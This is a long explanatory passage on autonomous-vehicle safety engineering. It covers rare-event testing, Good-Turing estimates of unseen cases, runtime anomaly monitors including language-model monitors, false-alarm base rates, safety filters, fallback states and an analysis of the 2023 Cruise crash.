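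| Surprises in a million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found and repaired | All 10, each seen about 100 times | About 995 |
| Surprises after the repairs | Almost none | One per 1,010 miles |

The shuttle's problems are nearly all fixed, while the taxi has improved by about 1%, even though its engineers made about a hundred times as many repairs. The shuttle would need about 7,000 test miles to halve its rate of surprises, and the taxi would need about 69 million.

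Some real surprises are more common than others, so a real taxi would improve quickly at first and then more slowly. It matters more whether a repair covers only the kind of surprise that prompted it. If training on one unusual stop sign also taught the car to handle 99 others, and every repair generalised this well, the taxi's 100,000 kinds of surprise would behave like 1,000, and a million miles would remove nearly two-thirds of the surprises. The heaviness of the tail therefore depends on both the road and how well the car generalises.

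In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", but he has since become more certain. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. Many of these cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round.

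Koopman also notes that retraining does not always correct a known problem, so assuming that repairs succeed is optimistic. Nobody has measured how many kinds of surprise a city taxi faces, so the argument does not prove that testing must fail. But it shows that a long list of repairs is poor evidence of progress unless the company also reports how often new kinds of surprise still turn up. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company could afford.

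### Estimating the share nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how much of the tail they have missed from the surprises they have met only once. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whose idea he built on. In its simplest form:

Chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events

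Suppose a test fleet has logged 10,000 surprises, and 400 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. If the fleet meets a surprise every 1,000 miles, it should meet a new kind about every 25,000 miles.

This works because the next event on the road should be about as likely to be new as an event picked at random from the log is to be unlike all the others. Of the 10,000 events in the log, 400 are the only one of their kind, so both chances are about 4%.

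The method easily separates the shuttle from the taxi. After a million miles, the shuttle's log contains about 1,000 surprises and no kind that occurs only once, so the estimate is zero. About 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the taxi's log are each the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. The method works only if the team keeps logging a kind of event after fixing how the car handles it. Otherwise a kind that the car met once before the fix and fifty times afterwards would still count as seen once.

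*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate to software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. The paper applies it to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. If no input has caused a failure yet, a failure would be something new, so the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than the chance that it reveals anything new. A test with no failures can therefore give a numerical upper limit on the remaining risk.

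The estimate depends on several assumptions, and road testing strains all of them:

- **The events are independent and come from the same conditions as future service.** Thirty encounters with one set of roadworks are closer to one event than to thirty. Testers who return to places where they found trouble also distort the sample. Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate despite a similar bias, but he ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, which produces far more events than a test fleet can log.
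- **Somebody has sorted the events into sensible kinds.** If the log treats "officer with a torch" and "officer with a torch in rain" as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. With a single kind called "something in the road", it will fall to zero.
- **The team notices the events.** If a car mistakes an officer for a pedestrian and happens to stop anyway, the encounter may never reach the log.

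*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can estimate the unseen share reliably for every distribution, so a tester must assume something about the distribution's tail.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to situations that appear too few times in a dataset to be useful. In both wearable motion-sensor data and hospital records, about 95% of the data fell into situations with fewer than five examples. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the hospital sample had only 275 admissions, divided by diagnosis code, and the researchers divided the sensor data very finely. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to a list of 14 activities produced 78 situations and increased the share with too few examples. The researchers also calculated these shares from observed frequencies,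 which give no weight to situations that never occurred, so the 95% includes rare situations but not unseen ones.

A 4% chance of encountering something new is also not the same as a 4% chance of harm. The next new situation might be a man in a chicken costume, whom the car avoids like any other pedestrian, or a collapsed bridge. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by its consequences. This is sensible for situations already in the log, but someone has to guess the weights for situations not yet seen.

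### Counting situations instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so testers also choose situations deliberately and check how the car handles them. Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have included. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives an example with three features that a scene either has or lacks. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, so test drives that include only one class have 12.5% coverage. Each additional feature doubles the number of classes, although some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking on a road with a single lane.

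Measured coverage depends on who chose the categories. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that a tester with two categories, motorway and everything else, can reach full coverage almost at once. It therefore distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether the data contain everything relevant about the operational design domain. A taxi company could test every combination of rain, darkness and pedestrians at traffic lights and report 100% coverage without including a police officer in the junction in any test.

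Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried to reduce this dependence on a list. They trained a neural network to sort recorded motorway traffic into categories by itself. They then treated the categories like collectable cards and asked how many recordings a company would need to complete the set. To allow for undiscovered categories, they added an imaginary one with a chosen probability and required the recordings to include it too.

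To have a 95% chance of including a rare category at least once, a company needs a number of independent recordings equal to about 3 divided by the category's probability. If one recording in 10,000 belongs to the category, the company needs about 30,000. Roßberg and colleagues found that a finer set of categories describes traffic better but takes more data to complete.

Their measure leaves out most of what has caused problems for driverless taxis. The network receives only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a lane closed by cones appears only as some cars changing lanes. The engineer also chooses how probable the imaginary category is. The method can show that the data probably include any category at least that common, but not whether rarer dangerous categories exist.

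### What simulation can replace

A simulator lets engineers repeat the officer's junction thousands of times without endangering an officer. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the parts of the world that matter to the test. Engineers need only correct positions, movements and signals to check whether the planner gives an officer priority over a green light, but they need realistic drops on the lens, reflections from wet asphalt and the right kind of jacket to check whether the camera recognises the officer in rain. If the simulated rain only darkens the picture, the detector could pass the test and still miss an officer in real rain.

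Failures in simulation are therefore easier to use than passes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* cites research in which even a crude simulator exposed faults in a robot's navigation software. An engineer can investigate such a failure and confirm it on a test track. A pass is evidence only if someone has shown that the simulator and the real machine behave alike in similar situations, for instance by staging some of the same scenes on the track.

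Knowing the risk in one scenario is also not enough to estimate the overall risk on the road. A thousand simulated junctions might show that the taxi fails 2% of the time when a bus hides the officer, but not how often buses hide officers. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the road testing needed to estimate the overall risk of driver assistance and automated driving. Several were promising, but all had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests.

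In 2018, Koopman raised a more basic objection, that simulators and closed test tracks test only "things you have thought of". Automatic scenario generation weakens this objection because software can produce combinations that no engineer considered, though how much it does so depends on what the software can vary.

### Generating rare scenarios

Engineers can find rare scenarios by searching existing recordings. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Waymo research in which 11 rare scenarios, including birds crossing the road and an out-of-control motorcycle, made up 0.03% of 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Xiong's team trained a model to rank recorded traffic by predicted risk, so that engineers can watch the most dangerous clips first. Given one hazardous clip and one ordinary clip, it ranks the hazardous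 one higher about 79% of the time. This could save a lot of viewing, but engineers who watch only the top of the list will miss some hazards. Because the model learned from a risk formula based on how vehicles move and how close they come, it might give a low rank to a quiet junction where an officer holds up a palm to stop traffic.

Another way is to make simulated road users behave dangerously. However, an aggressive enough truck can hit any car, and an unavoidable crash reveals nothing about the car's faults. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a generator called CARS. It starts from recorded traffic, picks the nearby road user best placed to cause a conflict, and steers it towards the car under test. It can switch to another road user as the scene develops. After a collision,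 the researchers calculate whether a careful and competent driver, as modelled in a United Nations regulation on automated driving, would have avoided it.

In city traffic, the model driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions that CARS produced, about twice the share for the best rival generator. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with two other models of safe driving, and found that 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three models and only 2.2% were unavoidable under all three. The generator did less well in traffic unlike its training data, where the main model driver would have avoided 76.4% of collisions on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. This may be partly because the model driver responds by braking, which helps less when another vehicle comes from the side.

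These percentages describe the generated collisions, not how often the car would crash on the road. The researchers tested research planners, so the results are also weak evidence about any commercial car. They measured variety by how evenly the collisions spread over three levels of braking difficulty, so a generator could score well by producing the same kind of cut-in at different speeds. CARS changes only how surrounding road users move, so it cannot produce a flooded road, a row of cones or an officer whose signal contradicts the lights.

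Language models can vary more in a test scenario than how things move. *A Local Agentic AI Framework* describes a generator that runs on a laptop and uses one model to write scenarios and another to criticise their realism before the simulation runs. Among the scenarios its simulator could represent, the generator found more rare hazardous cases than the older techniques its developers compared it with.

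Generators are most useful after road testing has revealed a new kind of event. Once a test driver has reported the local torch signal, for example, engineers can add it to the simulator and generate thousands of versions with different distances, weather and traffic. The team should leave these versions out of its Good-Turing count, because the generator set how often each one occurs. The torch signal should still count as one kind of event that has been seen once.

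## Recognising an unfamiliar situation during operation

However long a company tests its taxis, some will meet situations in service that nobody found in testing. A human driver often notices that something is odd and slows down before working out what it is. A runtime monitor is meant to play a similar role in a machine. It is a separate function that checks the system during operation and signals when the system's output is unreliable.

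Most monitors compute a single score that rises as the input or the behaviour departs from normal, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which describes a monitor for robots, says such a design should aim to separate failures from successes both reliably and early. These aims conflict because a lower threshold raises the alarm sooner, while there is still room to brake, but also causes more false alarms during ordinary operation.

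### What a monitor can measure

The score that takes the least computation is the component's own confidence. If a detector gives its best label 99%, the monitor does nothing, but if it gives only 40%, the monitor raises an alarm. This score measures how hard it is to choose among the labels the detector already has. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this differs from whether the input resembles the training data. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one or the other with high confidence, yet have low confidence on a blurred animal that could be either, even if the training data contained many blurred animals.

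Another score measures distance from the training data. Before choosing a label, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The monitor checks how far the new image's features are from those of the training images, usually allowing for how much each feature normally varies. If a feature averages 10 and typically varies by 2, a value of 16 differs from the average by three times the usual variation.

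The weakness of this method is that the network learned its features for a different purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. Given one dog and one image of a familiar kind, the distance score rated the dog as less familiar only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for other kinds, so an engineer would need to know in advance which kind the system would encounter.

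Engineers can also watch for disagreement between separately trained models, as Patel and Jung did with their four lidar networks. Such models can still share blind spots, and Li and colleagues conclude that neither combining models nor making them larger solves the underlying problem.

A monitor of the operational design domain checks stated conditions, such as whether a taxi is inside its service area and the rain is below the limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain how this differs from checking for unfamiliar inputs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few training images to learn the sign. A domain monitor would miss the rare sign because every stated condition holds. The monitor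 also depends on somebody having listed the right conditions. A rule that a flooded lane is outside the domain could have raised an alarm when Waymo's car detected the water in San Antonio.

Sensors can also contradict one another. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025) searched 100 hours of European driving for rare moments. The researchers had no true labels to test against, so they wrote rules for suspicious combinations, including severe rain on a dry road. Either one reading is wrong or something unusual is happening, such as a burst pipe spraying the windscreen. A system can similarly compare its lidar data with its list of detected objects. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, TransFuser++'s lidar recorded an obstacle that the model did not mark as an object, and a check for solid things missing from the list could have caught this.

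The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of monitor copes with the three kinds of novelty described earlier.

| Monitor | New object | Familiar objects in a new combination | Unusual behaviour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Distance from training data | If it looks different enough | Rarely | No |
| Disagreement between models | Sometimes | Rarely | Only if the models choose actions |
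| Operational design domain | Only if listed | Only if listed | Only if listed |
| Consistency between sensors | If one sensor registers it | Sometimes, as with a printed road | No |

Buyers of a monitor should ask what it was tuned to detect. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites research showing that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs are generally worse at detecting a model's own mistakes. A car with a monitor tuned this way may brake for an unfamiliar object, such as an elephant, but not when its model fails to recognise an ordinary pedestrian.

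### One limit for every manoeuvre

A domain monitor also needs a limit for each condition, such as how poor the camera image may become before the car should stop relying on it. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a single limit is enough. They ran NVIDIA's reasoning model Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 real driving clips, each degraded in eight ways, including fog, changes in brightness and four levels of random noise. They treated a noise level as safe if the average error of the planned path rose by less than 15%.

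Across all clips, the limit was a noise level of 50. For four of the six manoeuvres with enough clips, including junctions and stop signals, the limit was at least 70, the highest level tested. For lane keeping and following another vehicle, it was 50. An engineer might conclude that the monitor can be less strict at stop signals.

The failures at stop signals were worse, however. The researchers sorted the changes in the planned path into six severity bands, counting only cases in which the degraded images also changed the model's written explanation. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two most severe bands, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. During lane keeping, noise makes a car drift slightly, but at a stop signal it can change a decision to stop into a decision to go. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose two entries for each manoeuvre, one for how much noise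 the model tolerates and one for how badly it fails.

This is sensible, though the numbers are provisional. They come from one model and one dataset, the 15% limit is arbitrary, and severity means a large change of path, not a crash. The higher limit for stop signals is also uncertain, since it held in only 56% of repeated samples of the clips. But a carmaker may have few alternatives, because driving models of this kind do not supply well-calibrated confidence scores, and a company that buys one may not have the access needed to add them.

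### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can have excellent test results and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 moment in 10,000 is both dangerous and unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of these moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million moments, the results would be as follows (all the numbers in this example are illustrative):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
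|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| All other moments | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. The monitor rarely raises an alarm in an ordinary moment, but ordinary moments are so common that false alarms far outnumber real ones. If only one moment in a million were dangerous, about 1 alarm in 10,500 would be real.

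If a monitor for unfamiliar situations checks once a second and 1% of its checks give a false alarm, a self-driving taxi gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds, or about 12 on a 20-minute trip. If the taxi braked hard each time, the car behind might run into it. A monitor with this false alarm rate could justify easing off the accelerator, but not an emergency stop.

Passing the alarms to remote staff does not solve the problem. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would produce about 36,000 alarms an hour. If each alarm took 30 seconds to check, 300 people would have to work without a pause. Each person would check about 120 alarms an hour, of which roughly one would be real, and would be likely to dismiss it along with the false ones.

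For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in every 10,500 ordinary moments. Requiring two alarms in a row can bring it closer to that rate. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 1% to 0.01% of ordinary moments, but the monitor would miss about 10% of the dangerous moments instead of 5%. False alarms are seldom independent, though, because whatever causes one often persists. For example, a strange billboard that sets off the monitor will probably still be in view a second later.

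Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a monitor by its false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" out-of-distribution detector. The specification should also include how often dangerous situations are likely to occur, because a monitor with the same two rates can be useful in a mine but useless in a city.

### Traffic lights on the back of a truck

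A Tesla followed a truck that was carrying traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to define a semantic anomaly as a misleading arrangement of individually familiar things. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) collects twelve real cases that exposed weaknesses in automated cars, including lines of road salt that resemble lane markings, waving flags that a car mistook for traffic lights, and a traffic officer whose gestures a car could not interpret.

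Most of the monitors described so far would miss the problem with the truck carrying traffic lights. The detector correctly identifies the lights with high confidence. Their features are close to those of traffic lights in the training images, and a second model would give the same result. The taxi is in its service area in good weather, and the lidar confirms that there are solid objects where the camera shows them. The mistake is to treat the lights as signals that the taxi should obey, and none of these monitors checks for that.

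Elhafsi and colleagues reproduced such scenes in the CARLA simulator, with traffic lights on trucks and stop signs on billboards. All of these false cues made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a freeway. The researchers then tried using a language model as a monitor. An object detector turned each camera image into a written list, with items such as "traffic light on a truck", and the language model reasoned about whether any of them might confuse the car.

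Across these scenes and others with strange objects, such as an elephant in the next lane, the language model caught 92% of the anomalies. A score based on the detector's uncertainty caught 30%, and a distance score caught 48%. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary views, about three times the rate of the uncertainty score. An anomaly also counted as caught if the model raised a single alarm while the anomaly was in view. Many of the errors began in the object detector, which sometimes reported a real stop sign as being on a billboard that did not exist. When given correct descriptions, the language model caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

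The uncertainty score did better, however, at detecting plain mistakes by the car's object detector. It caught 80% of them and the language model caught 9%, both with false alarm rates above 40%. A language model reasoning about a list of objects cannot detect that the list is wrong, so it can supplement the older monitors but not replace them.

### Making language models fast enough

Speed is an obstacle to recognising unfamiliar situations during operation. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) divides the task between two models. A small, fast model compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier trouble-free operation, 20 times a second. If it finds nothing similar, it triggers a larger, slower model that reasons about whether the anomaly is dangerous. In tests on written scenes, the researchers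 set the fast model's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary observations. At 20 checks a second, that would give the slower model about one false alarm a second to assess.

The larger model, GPT-4, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and needlessly in 10% of harmless ones. A drone using this system keeps several safe landing places within reach while it waits for the model's answer. But the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, and in the hardware tests GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to shorten the wait by having the robot work out likely failures and safe goals during normal operation, before any alarm.

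Vision-language models can examine the image directly, without a written list in between. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) found in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* that general-purpose models took about 3 to 29 seconds per image and often missed anomalies. Results improved when a model first described the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before giving a verdict. The researchers used this slow method to label thousands of real road images and trained a small model on those labels. The small model took 0.08 seconds per image, caught 90.8% of the anomalies and classified 93.8% of the images correctly.

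That is fast enough for a car. However, half the test images contained anomalies, and the published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. If anomalies instead occurred once in 10,000 images, only about 1 alarm in 350 would be real. A language model also produced the initial test labels, which two people then reviewed, so the score may partly measure agreement with that model.

Video has been harder. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a vision-language model on practice clips for the hazard perception test that British learner drivers must pass. At about half a second per check, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards but raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal stretches. A more heavily compressed version of the model caught only 7 hazards, although compression had done little harm on still images. A company that compresses a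 monitor to fit a car's computer therefore needs to retest it on video.

Runwal and colleagues report that their system met its target of at least 80% real alarms on still images, 79% of which showed damaged roads. On video, where hazards were less common, 38% of alarms were real. The system also missed its target of catching 90% of hazards. The researchers warn against using it as the only layer of safety.

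Some of the same researchers then tried judging the car's behaviour as well as the scene. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) showed a vision-language model part of a clip that ended before the decisive moment, and asked whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor compared this answer with what the car did. If the answer was to continue past a stop sign printed on a billboard and the car stopped, the monitor raised an alarm. This method could in principle detect all three kinds of novelty, because it checks whether the car's action was right.

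The monitor was correct for 83% of 235 computer-generated clips, compared with 74.5% for the same model without the comparison step. In a closely related run, it detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. Failures to react are usually more dangerous. The monitor can judge a movement only after the car has made it, and the related run took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip. For now, it is better suited to finding incidents in recordings than to preventing them.

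| Work | Test material | Time per check | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Simulated drives | Two checks per simulated second | 92% | 22% |
| Sinha and colleagues, slow model | Written scenes | 18.9 s | 89% | 10% |
| Brusnicki and colleagues | Real images | 0.08 s | 91% | 3% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard test video | 0.5 s | 77% | 47% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated video | 46.9 s (related run) | 77% | 12% |

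The tests differ too much to rank the systems by comparing rows. A trained monitor is also a narrow learned component, and it has the same difficulty with unfamiliar situations as the system it monitors. After Adejumo and colleagues trained their model on some of the clips, it was right 93.6% of the time on new versions of scenes it had trained on, but only about 73% of the time on new groups of scenes. The second figure is the one that matters for a monitor, because a monitor is meant to catch new scenes.

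### A simple checker around a complex controller

Engineers can also leave the learned controller as it is and limit what it may do. A small program checks each planned action against a few fixed rules and overrides any action that breaks one. Hodge and colleagues call this a safety filter. The filter can be simple enough for engineers to prove that it always applies its rules correctly, which they cannot do for a large network.

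A basic rule is that the car must always be able to stop within the clear distance ahead. With a reaction time t, a speed v and a braking rate a, this means:

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) must be less than the clear distance

A car travelling at 18 metres per second (about 40 mph), with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 9 + 27 = 36 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle in its lane is closer than that, the checker brakes regardless of the learned planner's output. This keeps the car from driving into a stationary obstacle even when the planner is wrong, provided the brakes and road surface allow the assumed deceleration.

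*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) takes a similar view of language models, arguing that such checks must still be built and enforced using formal methods. Language models can still help engineers translate written requirements into logic, or predict what might happen next so that the checker can act earlier.

A proof about the checker assumes that the checker's information about its surroundings is correct. In Tempe, a checker using Uber's labels and predictions would have found the lane clear until about 1.5 seconds before impact, too late to stop. A more cautious checker could assume that any object might move into the lane at walking pace. When Herzberg was 74 metres ahead, the car still had time to stop comfortably. It would cover that distance in 3.7 seconds, while a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover about 5.5 metres. The checker would therefore have to slow the car for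 anyone within 5.5 metres of its path, which on many streets includes everyone on the nearest pavement.

Engineers can make the checker less dependent on the learned detector by giving it distances straight from the lidar. The checker would then brake for a solid object that the detector had mislabelled or missed. But it would still let the taxi drive between the cones into a closed lane if the lane was empty for the next 36 metres.

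## Choosing what the system does when it cannot cope

A monitor that detects trouble helps only if the machine then does something safe, and designers choose this fallback in advance. On the road, it usually ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable state, normally a stop, that the system enters when it cannot continue safely. The name is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the SAE document defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. For example, a taxi stopped on a railway crossing is stable but could be hit by a train.

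### Six options

| Option | Safe when | A hazard when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with caution | The car can stop within the distance it has checked, and the doubt is about something harmless | The doubt is about whether the road is open or passable |
| Slow down | Drivers behind have time to react | Other traffic is much faster |
| Stop in place | Traffic is slow and the car is easy to see | The car is in a junction, on a motorway or in the way of a fire engine |
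| Pull over | The system has established what is beside and under the car | Somebody is in the way, or the fault affects steering or perception |
| Hand over to a person on board | The person is alert, trained and has time | Only seconds remain, or the person is asleep |
| Ask a remote person | The car can wait safely for an answer | The car must act first, or many cars ask at once |

Slowing down is usually a good first response when the system is uncertain, because it leaves more time for the other options. Halving the speed also cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. But slowing down only postpones the decision, and on a fast road it risks a rear-end collision. If a taxi slows to 25 mph in 65 mph traffic, the truck behind closes on it at 40 mph.

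A car needs little more than working brakes to stop in place. Engineers can mark places where stopping is always bad, such as railway crossings and fire station exits, on the car's map, but they can't predict which street an ambulance will soon need.

Pulling over is harder because the car has to find a gap, check for cyclists and steer into the space, using the same sensors and software that the monitor may just have flagged as unreliable.

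The robotaxi company Cruise used a scale of five "degraded states", which assigned simpler manoeuvres to cars that could do less. The scale appears in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. A car with a trivial malfunction finishes its shift. As the malfunctions get worse, the car returns to the depot after its trip, pulls over, or slows gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. A car that has lost its main driving functions stops quickly in its lane.

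The principle is sound, but the scale ranks malfunctions, so it does not cover a car that misjudges its surroundings while all its parts are working.

A person on board needs time to take over. The same filing cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 65 mph, a car covers 58 to 87 metres in that time. Someone who has been reading needs longer. If they take ten seconds (an illustrative figure), the car travels 290 metres before they respond. Handover therefore suits problems that the system can detect far ahead, such as the edge of its service area. The car still needs another fallback in case the person does not respond.

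### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless Cruise car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

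Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. In its timeline, Exponent measured time from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
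| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent traced this to two errors. The software used the latest tracking data to work out which part of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidars could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on.

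Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, so it did not matter at this stage that it had stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian. The safeguard failed because it also depended on where she was. The dragging ended only because her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a degraded state. Otherwise, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

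Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise had remote staff who might have made this judgement. They connected within five seconds, according to Koopman, and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had begun to pull over three seconds earlier.

Koopman suggests that the design may have reflected public criticism of stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic. He recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until the system has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone under the car. This is the right priority in most cases, because moving can kill someone while waiting a minute only delays traffic. The rule needs a list of places where it does not apply, such as when the car has stopped on a railway line.

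Whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all is less clear. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough, but that was the moment she landed in the lane, which leaves no time to detect her. It concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman looks further back. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing directly in front of it, and it never considered that the Nissan might hit her, although its own predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before it reached her. A slower car would have had more room. (Cummings's statement that the car predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead seems too strong, since Koopman's timeline has it predicting at that point only that she would cross its lane.)

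Cruise also responded poorly after the car's final stop. Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander called them. The remote team had classed the crash as a "minor collision". By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played regulators a video without pointing out the dragging, over internet connections that sometimes failed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars, and NHTSA records the defect as software that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

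### Machines that cannot simply stop

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. A drone with several rotors can hover while it waits for help, but only for as long as its battery allows. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone has 12 minutes of battery left, needs 7 to reach the nearest landing site and keeps 2 in reserve. It can wait 3 minutes for an answer, and if none comes, it must then leave for the landing site.

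An aircraft's fallback is a place it can still reach, and that place changes during the flight. Landing at once may be right over an empty field but disastrous over a school playground. Cutting the power is safe only on the ground, as the incident with Amazon's two drones in Oregon showed. If the radio link fails, nobody can guide the aircraft, so it needs a route planned before take-off and known to air traffic controllers, who have to keep other aircraft away from it.

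A ship can stop, but slowly. If a cargo ship travels at 15 knots, about 7.7 metres per second, and slows by 0.01 metres per second every second (again illustrative), it needs

7.7² ÷ (2 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 metres

and about 13 minutes. Once stopped, it drifts. With rocks one nautical mile downwind and a drift of 2 knots, it has half an hour. An anchor helps only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds. Slowing has a limit too, because a rudder works only when water flows past it, and a ship that is barely moving may be unable to steer out of another's way. In open water the safest choice may be to hold a slow, steady course that other crews can predict. In a narrow channel the ship may need tugs or a pilot on board before it enters, since neither can arrive in time once something has gone wrong.

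### What a remote person can supply

Remote assistance can restore some of the contextual judgement lost when there is no human driver. For example, when one of Aurora's driverless trucks meets an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a specialist, who suggests what to do. The truck's software acts on the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so (Aurora, 2026). Some companies give remote staff more control, such as Tesla, whose staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

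A person helping remotely gets only what the sensors send, and cannot smell smoke or crouch to look under the car. A camera on the Cruise car that dragged a woman recorded her legs throughout, but such footage is useful only if someone looks at it in time.

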